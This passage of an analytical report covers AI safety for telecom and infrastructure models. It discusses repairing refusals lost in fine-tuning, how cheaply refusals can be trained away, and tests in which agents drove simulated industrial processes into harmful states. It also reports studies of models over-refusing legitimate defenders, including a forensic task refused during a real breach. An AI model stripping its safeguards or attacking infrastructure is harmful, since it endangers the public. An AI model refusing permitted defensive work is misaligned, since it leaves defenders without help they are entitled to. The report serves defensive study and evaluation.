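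RefusalGuard differs from LoRA by editing activations and adding a penalty. In a further experiment with the same editing modules but no penalty, harmful compliance rose from 7% to 41%. Adding the penalty with a λ of 0.1 limited harmful compliance to 12% and lowered the score on useful tasks from 78.1% to 77.2%. With a λ of 0.5, harmful compliance stayed at 7%, but the score on useful tasks fell to 74.9%. The penalty therefore provides most of the protection, and a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for it.

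The paper also reports a stress test in which models were trained on ten harmful examples. Llama-3.1 then complied with 69% to 75% of harmful requests under LoRA, but at most 2% under RefusalGuard. Mathematics accuracy was 67% under RefusalGuard and 76% under LoRA, a much larger gap than after harmless training. Oddly, RefusalGuard's models complied less often after training on the harmful examples than after training on medical questions. The paper doesn't discuss this, but the ten examples may have changed the model very little once the penalty blocked the most direct way of learning from them.

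RefusalGuard's penalty can only preserve refusals that the original model has. A base model has none, so a team that starts from one, as the Tele-LLMs team did, must first teach it to refuse.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods suit different situations, because they need different materials and fit in at different points:

| Method | When it applies | What it needs | New training of the specialised model |
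|---|---|---|---|
| SafeInstruct | During training, or in an extra round | Harmful questions with refusals | Yes |
| SafeLoRA | After training | Base and chat versions of the original model | No |
| SafeMERGE | After training | The same, plus a copy of the chat model tuned on refusals | No |
| SPECTRA | After training | The original chat model, harmful and harmless prompts | No |
| RefusalGuard | During training | The original chat model, prompts that reveal its refusal directions | Yes |

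A developer about to fine-tune a chat model has little reason not to use SafeInstruct. Its refusals are free to download, it requires no change to the training program, and in the telecom tests it removed most of the harmfulness that fine-tuning had added. RefusalGuard might protect better, but it replaces the usual training method, and nobody has compared the two directly.

For a model that is already trained, SafeMERGE has the best results in telecoms and SPECTRA has the better record on false refusals. SafeMERGE needs an extra copy of the model, but a developer can reuse that copy for every model built on the same original. Djuhera and colleagues also found that tuning the copy on more refusals doesn't always make it better. For Qwen-2, the copy tuned on 500 examples scored 6.8% on DirectHarm, where lower is better, and the one tuned on 2,500 scored 9.2%.

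All the methods applied after training have settings to adjust. A developer who adjusts them only until harmful answers disappear will tend to end up with a model that refuses too many legitimate requests, so the test prompts need to include both harmful and legitimate requests.

The evidence behind these choices comes from models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and most of it from fixed lists of plain requests. The SafeMERGE paper deliberately leaves out attempts to trick the model. It checks its main judge against a second one and finds similar trends, but the telecom study has no such check. In the telecom study, the token-by-token behaviour of a Llama model repaired with SafeMERGE closely matched that of the original chat model. This suggests that the repair worked, but also that the repaired model probably inherits the original's weaknesses, including refusals that depend on the first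 few words.

### People who hold the weights

These repairs help when the person who controls the model wants it to refuse. An operator might run a telecom model for thousands of employees and contractors who can only send it questions. Restored refusals then apply to everyone who uses it, including an insider with bad intentions or an intruder with a stolen account.

A person who downloads the weights doesn't have to use a protective penalty, and the LoRA results in the *RefusalGuard* stress test show how little training it takes to remove refusals. Repairing a published model also leaves earlier copies in circulation, so people who have the current Tele-LLMs could keep using them even if the team released a repaired version.

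Tamper-resistance methods are meant to make refusals harder to remove. In their overview of defences, Djuhera and colleagues list several that are applied before the original model's release, including TAR, which is designed for open-weight models. These methods disturb or attack the model during safety training, or add constraints, so that later fine-tuning does less damage to its safeguards. A telecom company that starts from another company's model depends on that company to have used them. They may also conflict with specialisation, because a model that resists harmful fine-tuning may resist harmless fine-tuning as well.

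Another approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals can't reveal it. This is difficult to do with the public standards a telecom model learns from, because engineers need the same passages on authentication and signalling that would interest an attacker. Filtering makes more sense for an operator's own material, such as the radio settings that the student in Taiwan needed to stop the trains. An operator could keep passwords, configurations and network plans out of the training data and let the model retrieve them only for staff with permission to see them.

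Filtering is limited because a determined attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model on the missing documents or paste them into the prompt. This requires the documents and knowledge of which ones matter, so filtering is most useful against people who lack both.

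## Which infrastructure requests should a model refuse, and how is that tested?

A network engineer, a security tester and an attacker can ask a telecom model the same question in the same words, so a refusal policy has to use information beyond the wording or accept some mistakes. One framework from 2026 bases refusals on what the answer would contribute to an attack, and another bases them on which system the attack would hit. In tests, general models applied neither criterion reliably. Their refusals depended heavily on wording, so they refused some defenders and helped with some tasks they arguably should have refused.

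### Four grounds for refusing

Suppose someone asks a model to explain, in general terms, why a 2G phone can connect to a false base station. Textbooks explain that a 2G network checks the phone's identity without proving its own. An engineer planning to retire a 2G network might ask this, and so might someone who wants to eavesdrop.

A model could decide by stated intent. How much a statement reveals depends on who would make it:

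odds of an attacker after the statement = odds before × P(statement | attacker) / P(statement | defender).

A user's stated intent is useful mainly when it is bad. Anyone can claim to be writing training material, so that claim should change little. Hardly any defender would say they wanted to listen to a neighbour's calls, so that statement is a good reason to refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused one request and complied with another for the same actions because the introductions differed. The actions included copying files likely to contain passwords and deleting access logs, which should have raised doubts with either introduction.

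The 2G explanation is harmless enough to give to anyone, but identity matters a great deal for a request to test a live base station, which an operator's security team may do and a stranger may not. A claim of identity in the prompt is no more reliable than a claim of good intent, so the check has to happen outside the model, for instance through a staff login. Nobody can impose that check on a person who has downloaded the weights.

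If the model judges a request by its content, it gives everyone the 2G explanation and refuses everyone who asks for a working set-up to intercept calls. False claims then don't help anyone get the set-up, but the model also refuses legitimate testers who need it.

The 2G explanation has no particular target, so a rule based on targets would allow it too. The same rule would treat a practice network in a laboratory differently from an operator's live network. A chatbot has to rely on the user to say which kind of network is involved, while an agent can sometimes check by examining the network.

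### Judging by what the answer contains

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, base refusal on the technical content of a request and ignore its stated purpose. Security experts wrote and labelled prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly malicious. They then looked for pairs that seemed alike but deserved different decisions, and kept five criteria that separated them:

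| Criterion | What it measures | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack's work the answer would do | 4, from almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How severe, widespread and lasting the harm could be | 5, from negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer shows | 4, from a layperson's to that of an expert with 10 or more years' experience |
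| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | 4, from negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such requests | 5, from almost never to routinely |

Contribution and complexity together estimate how much the answer would raise an attacker's chance of success, which is close to operational uplift. An answer that shows little expertise adds little to what a web search would provide. Risk estimates the harm if the attack succeeds.

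One answer can help with several attacks, and Linder and colleagues suggest taking either the average or the highest of their expected harms. The choice matters for infrastructure. If an answer helped with nine minor attacks, each with an expected harm of 1, and one attack on a power grid with an expected harm of 100, the average would be 10.9 and the highest 100.

The paper's example of catastrophic risk is a request to change a hospital's backup power system. Two of the request's three instructions look like routine maintenance, but the other could delay the switch to emergency power. Banning the whole topic would stop the hospital's engineers from getting help with the routine work, while a model that checked only the request's general purpose might miss the dangerous instruction.

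Another example compares two requests for help in making a program start automatically, one on Windows computers and one on a Cisco network device. Three established classifications of attacks treat the requests identically, but the experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more complex and less common among legitimate users. The rating for how common it is might be wrong for a telecom model, whose users work on network equipment every day. Linder and colleagues say that frequency ratings should probably come from collected data instead of expert opinion. For a specialised model, that data would need to come from its own users.

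The criteria don't determine a decision until someone sets the thresholds. The strictest sample policy allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would probably allow the 2G explanation. Taken literally, though, it would refuse to convert picture files to another format, which the paper lists as having negligible defensive benefit. It would also refuse the Windows request, which the paper describes as having legitimate uses. Such a policy needs a filter to first select the requests that concern security, and even then it would refuse a lot of ordinary administration.

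Linder and colleagues don't test whether a model that follows such a policy makes better decisions. They also don't say how often their experts agreed overall, though they report a disagreement over whether one task needed an apprentice's or a practitioner's skill. The framework rates each prompt separately, so an attacker could divide a harmful job into requests that all look minor. It also gives the same rating to explaining an action and carrying it out, which is a serious gap for an agent connected to a live network. Linder and colleagues propose adding a criterion to separate the two.

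### Judging by the target

In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) base refusals first on the target. Under their Cybersecurity Refusal Framework, agents should always refuse offensive work against government, healthcare, power grid and transport systems, always help with obvious practice targets, and decide by context in all other cases. Jones and colleagues call the always-refuse list a starting point, and it does not include communications or water. An agent would therefore have to decide by context whether to help attack a mobile network, and the framework gives the least guidance for such cases.

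The always-refuse rule also blocks legitimate security testing, which hospitals and power companies need. Jones and colleagues argue that an agent can't reliably verify that a user has permission, since documents are easy to forge. This argument is good for a model open to the public but weaker for a power company's internal model, because the company can identify its own security staff before giving them access.

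Jones and colleagues tested eight general models as agents on 29 website security tasks, all set in the four always-refuse areas. In the easiest of three tiers, the targets were practice servers. Some appeared under the address of a real public site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every such task, although the target was harmless. In the middle tier, the researchers combined real organisations' websites with vulnerable pages that the researchers hosted on their own machine. They wanted an agent to examine the site, recognise that it was real and refuse, which happened in 18 of 800 runs (about 2%). GPT-5.2 refused 62% of these tasks, usually without examining the site, while six of the eight models refused 5% or fewer, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused none.

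The tiers differ in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of wording. The hardest tier gives better evidence that the target mattered little. In it, agents had to study unaltered public websites and plan a security assessment. The researchers showed the models their first view of the site and asked whether it was real, and the models said it was in 44% to 98% of cases. Yet six models refused no tasks, and the most cautious refused 13%. Jones and colleagues conclude that refusals depended almost entirely on the user's request rather than the setting.

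Some of these runs were not clearly mistakes, since a hospital's own security tester might ask for the same plan. The tasks also cover only websites, and Jones and colleagues note that the more dangerous targets are internal systems, which this kind of test can't reach. None of the eight models was specialised for an infrastructure field.

### What refusing too much costs

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured the opposite error, refusing to help defenders. They used 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender. They tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, and used a program to search the answers for phrases typical of refusals.

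The program counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate was highest for some of the most important work: 43.8% for making systems harder to attack, 34.3% for analysing malware and 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities. The models refused no requests for log analysis.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word from a list of 11 attack-related terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The two groups contain different requests, and those with attack terms may have asked for riskier things, although Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning. The percentages imply that only about 118 conversations contained a listed term. These account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so the listed words can't explain most of them. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole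 prompt predicted refusals much better than one that used only the listed terms and claims of permission. The models were apparently responding to a broader resemblance to harmful requests.

Defenders who said they had permission were refused more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%). When a request included both an attack term and a claim of permission, the refusal rate was 50%, but that figure is based on only about ten conversations, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 24% to 76%.

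To test whether the claims caused refusals, Campbell and colleagues removed them from refused prompts and resubmitted the prompts. The overall refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they resubmitted only refused prompts, the rate could not have risen, and models would probably have answered some of those prompts the second time even without any change. Resubmitting the same prompts unchanged would show how much of the fall was due to chance.

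The count of refusals is also uncertain. Three people checked 200 answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had marked 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds. Their figure of 80% agreement implies that the program wrongly marked 35 answers as refusals and missed 5. If the sample contained equal numbers of marked and unmarked answers, which would explain the 50%, the corrected overall rate is

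0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 ≈ 0.123.

The errors nearly cancel because unmarked answers are much more common. The true rate could therefore be close to 12%, although the 5 missed refusals are too few for a precise estimate.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can choose models that don't refuse. This is only partly true, since the intruder in the Monterrey case used commercial models with safety training. But a refusal during an attack can do damage. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* reports that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, investigated a breach of its systems in July 2026, its usual cloud model refused to do the forensic work. Switching to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Cisco, which sells security products, also offers the plausible opinion that most organisations could not switch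 so easily.

Others have since made similar complaints. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, object that safety training does not distinguish between fields or degrees of potential harm. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that experts fear developers might remove abilities defenders need if the developers expect to be punished for models that can find vulnerabilities.

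AI companies have responded by checking who is asking. According to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber make models less likely to refuse authorised defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. Linder and colleagues suggest several levels of access, from simple registration to full identity checks. An operator with its own model could similarly link the model's permissions to staff roles.

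### What other tests cover

Broad safety tests include infrastructure but provide little information about it. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk. Its eight industrial areas include "Industry and Infrastructure", healthcare and finance. Nearly all the models did well on industrial safety, and much worse on risks from autonomous agents. The good result is only mildly reassuring for infrastructure, because an average over many areas can hide a poor result in one of them. If harmful answers rose by 40 percentage points in one of eight equally weighted areas, the average would rise by only five.

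Chen, Liu and colleagues' *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tests agents in simulated workplaces, including one for telecommunications. The telecom agents handle customer service, with 11 types of ordinary task such as billing, outages and technician visits. Seven of the eight risk categories concern customer data, accounts, money or support tickets. The other, network intrusion, covers unauthorised access to network functions and changes to their settings. The telecom test is therefore more relevant to a company's customer service agent than to a model that helps engineers run the network.

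Its method is more useful than its coverage. Each harmful task has a program that checks what happened in the simulated system, such as whether the agent issued an unauthorised refund. This catches harmful steps that a judge reading only the final answer would miss. In the legal part of the test, one agent based on GPT-5.2 left 81 harmful tasks incomplete, but in 22% of them it had already taken harmful steps, such as sending an email. A network agent could likewise change a setting and then refuse to continue.

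Chen and colleagues test ordinary tasks as well as harmful ones. In telecoms, GPT-5.2 in the OpenClaw agent program completed 75.5% of ordinary tasks and 41.8% of the harmful tasks that a malicious user requested. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code completed 68.2% of the ordinary tasks and 22.6% of the harmful ones. The harmful requests used persuasion techniques that the team had refined against an earlier GPT model, so the comparison may be unfair to GPT-5.2.

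The exercise on TelecomGPT is the only one of these tests to use a telecom-specialised model, but it dealt with false claims, not requests for hazardous help. According to Bariah, it used 25 prompts, including a claim that 6G was already in commercial use. Of the successful attempts, 43.5% fitted no specific category, 20.5% concerned history and 19.4% concerned radio frequencies. Bariah doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. She recommends quarterly exercises and a standard telecom test, and either could include requests for help with attacks.

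### A sound refusal test

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on TeleHarm. To prevent this, telecom engineers could match each of its 125 harmful prompts with a legitimate request that involves the same equipment and vocabulary. For example, they could pair a request for help running a false base station against strangers' phones with a request for help detecting false base stations. The two requests in each pair must differ in a way the model can detect, such as in what the answer would contain or which system it concerns. If they differed only in the user's hidden intention, no model could do better than chance at telling them apart.

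The natural score is the share of pairs in which the model answers the legitimate prompt and refuses the harmful one. Suppose that a model ignores the difference and refuses every prompt independently with probability q. It then gets a pair right with probability

q(1 − q),

which is never more than 25%. A model that refuses everything, or nothing, scores zero. A score well above 25% shows that the model can tell the prompts apart. The two kinds of error should still appear separately, because an operator may consider one much worse than the other.

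Telecom engineers should then grade the answers for correctness and detail without knowing which model wrote them. Their grades would distinguish vague suggestions from accurate plans, which a judge model's "unsafe" label does not. They would also identify responses to legitimate prompts that are not refusals but are too vague to use. At least two engineers should grade each answer in a shared sample and report how often they agree, since even experienced security staff disagree about how much skill a task takes.

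Each prompt also needs several attempts. If a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, the chance that it complies at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A test with one attempt per prompt would record an average compliance rate of 10%, even though an attacker who tried ten times would usually succeed. Both figures are worth reporting. The test still needs a wide range of prompts, because repeating one prompt doesn't show how the model responds to other requests.

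To show what specialisation changed, researchers have to give the original model the same prompts with the same settings. They should then compare the two models prompt by prompt. Let b be the number of harmful prompts that only the specialised model answers, c the number that only the original answers, and n the total. The change in the rate of harmful answers is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about

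√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose the original model answers 10 of 125 harmful prompts and the specialised model answers 30, including 9 of those 10. Then only the specialised model answers 21 of the prompts (b), and only the original answers 1 (c). The increase is 16 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.5 points, or 4.5 points if the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated. The same calculation for the legitimate prompts would show whether specialisation, or a later repair, had made the model refuse more requests from its intended users.

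Testing two models on 250 prompts, with five attempts at each, produces 2,500 answers. Grading them all once at two minutes each would take about 83 hours, which is manageable. It would take less time if a program set aside the obvious refusals and people checked a sample of those.

An operator that gives the model tools or different levels of access has to test the whole system too. The operator should try the same requests from accounts with different permissions, include harmful tasks split across several messages, and check the state of a simulated network after each run.

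## How far can current models carry an attack on industrial systems in tests?

In laboratory tests, the strongest general models can use an industrial controller to hold a simulated process in a harmful state. In the most detailed test, GPT 5.5 did this in 38 of 48 attempts, and four other models together did it in 37 of 192. The researchers had given the models a network connection to the controller, and there were no operators to intervene. Newer models have since broken into a well-protected office network in a separate test, so attackers may now find it easier to get such a connection.

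### Why an accepted command may do nothing

A test on an office network usually ends when an agent has copied a file or gained administrator rights. On a plant's network, the equivalent is getting a controller to accept a command, which may not affect the plant at all. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons why changing a controller's stored data can have no lasting effect: the changed value may have no role in the process, the program may overwrite it, or the change may be too weak to keep the process in a different state.

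Suppose an intruder switches on the pump that fills a water tank. If the controller recalculates ten times a second whether the pump should run, the intruder's command lasts at most a tenth of a second. To overfill the tank, the intruder has to find a change that the controller doesn't undo, and even then a mechanical float valve might shut off the supply.

The chance of physical harm is therefore a product of several chances:

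P(harm) = P(access) × P(accepted change | access) × P(harm | accepted change).

An office-network test roughly measures the first factor. A model could do very well on it and still be unlikely to cause harm. For example, if the three chances were 90%, 90% and 5%, their product would be only about 4%.

### Operating a digital substation

Substations are where a power grid changes voltage and switches lines, and many now run on networked computers. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five general models on 81 tasks set in such substations. In 30 tasks the model answers questions about a substation's configuration files, and in another 30 it analyses recorded network traffic. The remaining 21 require it to act on a live system, for instance by opening or closing a circuit breaker.

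The live system is a software copy of a substation device and is not connected to a grid. For tasks that change something, a program checks the device's recorded state instead of relying on the agent's claim. A success therefore shows that the device accepted a relevant change, which is the second factor in the product above, but not what would have happened to the power supply.

Keppler and colleagues ran the models in two conditions. In one, the agents had to rely almost entirely on general command-line programs. In the other, they also had CritLayer, a set of purpose-built tools that handle the substation's communication.

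| Model | Live systems, without tools | Live systems, with tools | All tasks, without tools | All tasks, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% | 69.9% | 86.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% | 67.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% | 69.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% | 36.3% | 56.5% |

Without the tools, the five models averaged 78% on configuration files, 70% on recorded traffic and 41% on live systems. With the tools, the live-system average nearly doubled to 79%, while the recorded-traffic average rose only to 77%. General models evidently already know the vocabulary and file formats of substations well. GPT-5.1, for example, answered 95.7% of the configuration tasks correctly without the tools. The models mostly lacked a reliable way to turn that knowledge into correctly formed messages. Ordinary software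 supplied it without further training, which matters for whether an attacker would need a specialised model.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Keppler and colleagues write that the tools raised overall success from 58.1% to 77.8%, but the scores in the table average 65.3% without tools and 83.4% with them. They also report overall accuracies for GPT-5.1 (86.4%), Qwen3.5 (76.6%) and GPT-5 nano (43.3%) that each lie about a third of the way from the model's combined score without tools to its combined score with them. The simplest explanation is that these overall figures pool both kinds of run, with about twice as many runs without tools.

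Keppler and colleagues' account of the live tasks is harder to reconcile with the table. They write that agents did badly on the tasks with the most serious effects, such as disabling a protective function, and that they "consistently fail" to identify which values they can change. That can't be true of GPT-5.1 with tools. If it attempted each of the 21 live tasks three times, a score of 98.1% means about one failure in 63 attempts. The description fits runs without tools, where Qwen3.5 scored 25.5%, and it may also fit the weaker models. Separate scores for the most serious tasks in each condition would show whether the tools solved the problem or only helped with the easier tasks.

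Either way, a model's score without tools is a poor guide to what it could do for a capable attacker, who needs to write such tools only once. Attempts are also quick and cheap, as the median GPT-5.1 run took 25 seconds and cost three cents.

### From a controller to a physical process

PLCBench tests whether an agent can go beyond getting a change accepted and cause a lasting physical effect. Zhou and colleagues connected four real controllers, each from a different manufacturer, to simulations of a plant. The simulation sent sensor values to the controller, which responded as it would in a factory, and the simulation then calculated what happened next. The simulated processes were a single tank, a heating process, a process in which both level and temperature matter, and four connected tanks.

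Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and readings from the process. It received no information about how the controller communicated, what its program did or which stored values controlled the plant, and had an hour and 100 actions to work this out. Five general models attempted every combination of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. Zhou and colleagues had first checked that each process stayed stable without interference and that a script with full knowledge of the set-up could reach the harmful goal, so a failure reflects the agent and not a broken or impossible test.

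A program divided each run into stages, using records of the network traffic, the controller and the simulated process:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 | 49 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 | 49 |
| Changed a stored value | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 | 4 |
| Held the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
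| Held the full harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

Overall, the agents succeeded in 75 of 240 attempts (31.3%). Nearly all the failures came at the start or the end of the attack. Once an agent could read a controller's data, it almost always changed something relevant, partly because the laboratory controllers were deliberately writable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that operators limit which values a connection may change and reject changes that conflict with the current state of the process. They did not test whether these checks would stop the agents.

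Two of the four controllers accounted for 96 of the 98 runs that ended before the agent had read any data. Agents usually failed to find the service on one of them, and on the other they always found it but could rarely communicate with it. Each type of interface appeared on only one controller, so the experiment can't show whether the interface or some other feature of the device caused these failures.

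A follow-up test supports the idea that unfamiliar interfaces were the obstacle. Zhou and colleagues ran the same four processes on a software controller with a single, widely used interface. In all 60 runs, agents made a change that affected the process, compared with 57% of runs on the real controllers. Half of the 60 runs reached the harmful goal, close to the 55% success rate among real-controller runs that had made such a change. The simpler interface therefore helped agents affect the process but didn't help them control the plant once they had done so.

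### One model was far ahead

The overall rate of 31.3% hides a large difference between GPT 5.5 and the other models:

| Model | Runs that reached the harmful goal (of 48) | Success rate | Combinations with at least one success (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 79.2% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 31.3% | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 18.8% | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 16.7% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 10.4% | 3 |

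The 95% interval for GPT 5.5 runs from 67% to 92% and doesn't overlap with any other model's. The intervals for the other four overlap one another, so their order is uncertain.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that two barriers remain: getting a usable connection to the controller and turning a relevant change into a lasting effect. The second barely hindered GPT 5.5, which reached the harmful goal in 38 of the 40 runs in which it made a relevant change. The other four models together did so in 37 of 97. Eight of GPT 5.5's ten failures happened because it never managed to read data from one of the two difficult controllers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, often failed to make its effects last. It disturbed the process in 20 of the 23 runs in which it made a relevant change, but held the harmful goal in only five.

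GPT 5.5 succeeded in all three attempts at only nine of the 16 combinations. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of limited repeatability, but a model with a steady 79% chance of success per attempt would be expected to do so in about half of them, since 0.79³ is 0.49. Such failures would not hold back an attacker who can try again. At the same rate, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 99%, and GPT 5.5 did reach the goal at least once in every combination.

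Some processes were harder to control than others. After a relevant change, agents reached the harmful goal in 74% of runs with the single tank, 56% with each of the two heated processes, and 33% with the four connected tanks. The four-tank process required agents to push one tank to a high level while keeping another within a middle range, even though changing one affected the other. A real plant has many more connected parts, so the difficulty might grow considerably. But most of the decline in success comes from the weaker models, and the data can't show at what point a process would become too complicated for GPT 5.5.

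### Learning the process by experiment

Kaspersky and Help Net Security argued that most attackers lack process knowledge. PLCBench suggests that an agent can acquire some of it during the attack. The agents started with a general description of the process, then changed one or a few values at a time, watched the readings and adjusted their next attempt. Successful GPT 5.5 runs took a median of 38 actions.

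How much an agent can learn this way depends on what it can see. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the runs with more process data, such as intermediate measurements and the state of the control program. They used only the two easier controllers and left out the single tank. Agents made a relevant change about as often with the extra data (89 runs) as without it (86 runs), but the share of those runs that reached the harmful goal rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the increase would be about 5 to 34 percentage points. The true interval is probably wider, because runs with the same controller and process resemble one another.

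Operators need detailed process data to run a plant safely, so it can't be withheld from everyone. Zhou and colleagues recommend that permission to see this data should not automatically include permission to change anything. The result is also consistent with the US agencies' view that the Siemens activity was preparation.

Learning by experiment is much easier in a simulation than in a plant. A failed attempt in PLCBench had no consequences, and there were no operators to notice a tank behaving oddly. In a real plant, operators could switch to manual control, disconnect the controller or shut the process down. Of the 115 runs that produced an abnormal state, 40 never reached the full goal, so staff may have time to react, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much.

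The simulated plants were also simpler and less well protected than many real ones. Each had one controller, and the harmful goals were states that its protective logic did not completely rule out. The test did not include independent safety equipment, which keeps working when someone alters the controller's data and which Zhou and colleagues recommend where the consequences could be serious. They also did not assess whether 30 seconds in the harmful state would damage anything. The 79% success rate therefore applies to a small, unattended process whose controller was already within reach, and it is not a sound estimate for an attack on a working plant.

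The scores could also understate the models' ability, because Zhou and colleagues count an explicit refusal as a failure. But refusals can't explain most of the results. At least 82 of the 165 failed runs continued until the agent had used up its actions or time, which a model that had declined the task would not normally do.

### Getting as far as the controller

PLCBench leaves out the break-in. Researchers study longer attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice or testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one range in which an agent must complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and another with a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Performance rose in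 proportion to the logarithm of the computing effort spent on each attempt:

progress ≈ a + b log C,

where C is the amount of computing and a and b are constants for a given model and range. Each doubling of the budget thus adds about the same amount of progress, and AISI observed no plateau. This is a reason to treat results under a fixed limit, such as the 100 actions in PLCBench, as a measure of what a model can do with that budget. GPT 5.5 had reached the harmful goal in 28 runs after 50 actions and in 38 after 100, so a larger allowance would probably have produced a few more successes.

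None of the seven models is recent enough to show how today's strongest models would do on AISI's industrial range. AISI's latest result, from December 2026, is from an office network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the protected research part of this network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the models only a goal and had not planted a route for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

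The result matters for industrial attacks because an intruder usually has to get through an office network first. The Astra models might have done better against the barrier that stopped the intruder in Monterrey. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. A deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team.

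*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test that covered both breaking into a network and taking control of the machinery. Booz Allen, a consultancy, built a copy of a manufacturing plant's network with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. It gave the models the network's boundaries but no engineering documents. The models met all eight objectives, and in the last, they took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

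Booz Allen's test connects stages of an attack that the other tests examine separately. However, Help Net Security does not name the models or say how many attempts each objective took, so the eight successes are weaker evidence of how reliably the models succeed. Moving an arm also takes less control than holding a process in a harmful state. The test's rules required a person to approve any physical action, so someone could have stopped the models at the most important moment. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models, but they often found another way. They mostly relied on default passwords and the equipment's normal functions, as a skilled engineer might. The main gain was speed, as Dragos also concluded about Monterrey.

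In both of these tests the model worked largely alone. AISI did not measure how much a model could achieve with an attacker who understands industrial equipment and could correct its mistakes. A project for defenders gives a rough idea. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic, a partner in the project, reports that this took far less time than a human expert would have needed. Anthropic describes the work as a proof of concept, so it shows that combining a model with human expertise is useful, but not how much an attacker would gain.

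### Planning without acting

Frenos, an industrial security company, tested whether models could plan an attack but did not have them carry it out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos gave ten models 2,520 attempts to produce complete attack plans. Three models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts. Frenos did not name any of the models.

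The models received a good deal of help in this test. According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, an Italian report on the study, they were given information about the target, the access they already had, the actions available to them and the goal. They had to arrange the actions into a sequence that would work, and a simulator checked the result. The test left out the step that caused agents the most trouble in PLCBench, which was discovering how to communicate with the equipment. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the plans sometimes omitted a critical step or assumed access that the attacker did not have.

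The ten models fall into groups with very different scores:

| Group | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9%, 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8%, 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

It is odd that no frontier model scored between 32% and 89%, and that an open-weight model did better than three of them. Refusals might explain this. If a model refuses a share r of the requests and succeeds in a share s of the attempts it makes, its score is

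(1 − r)s.

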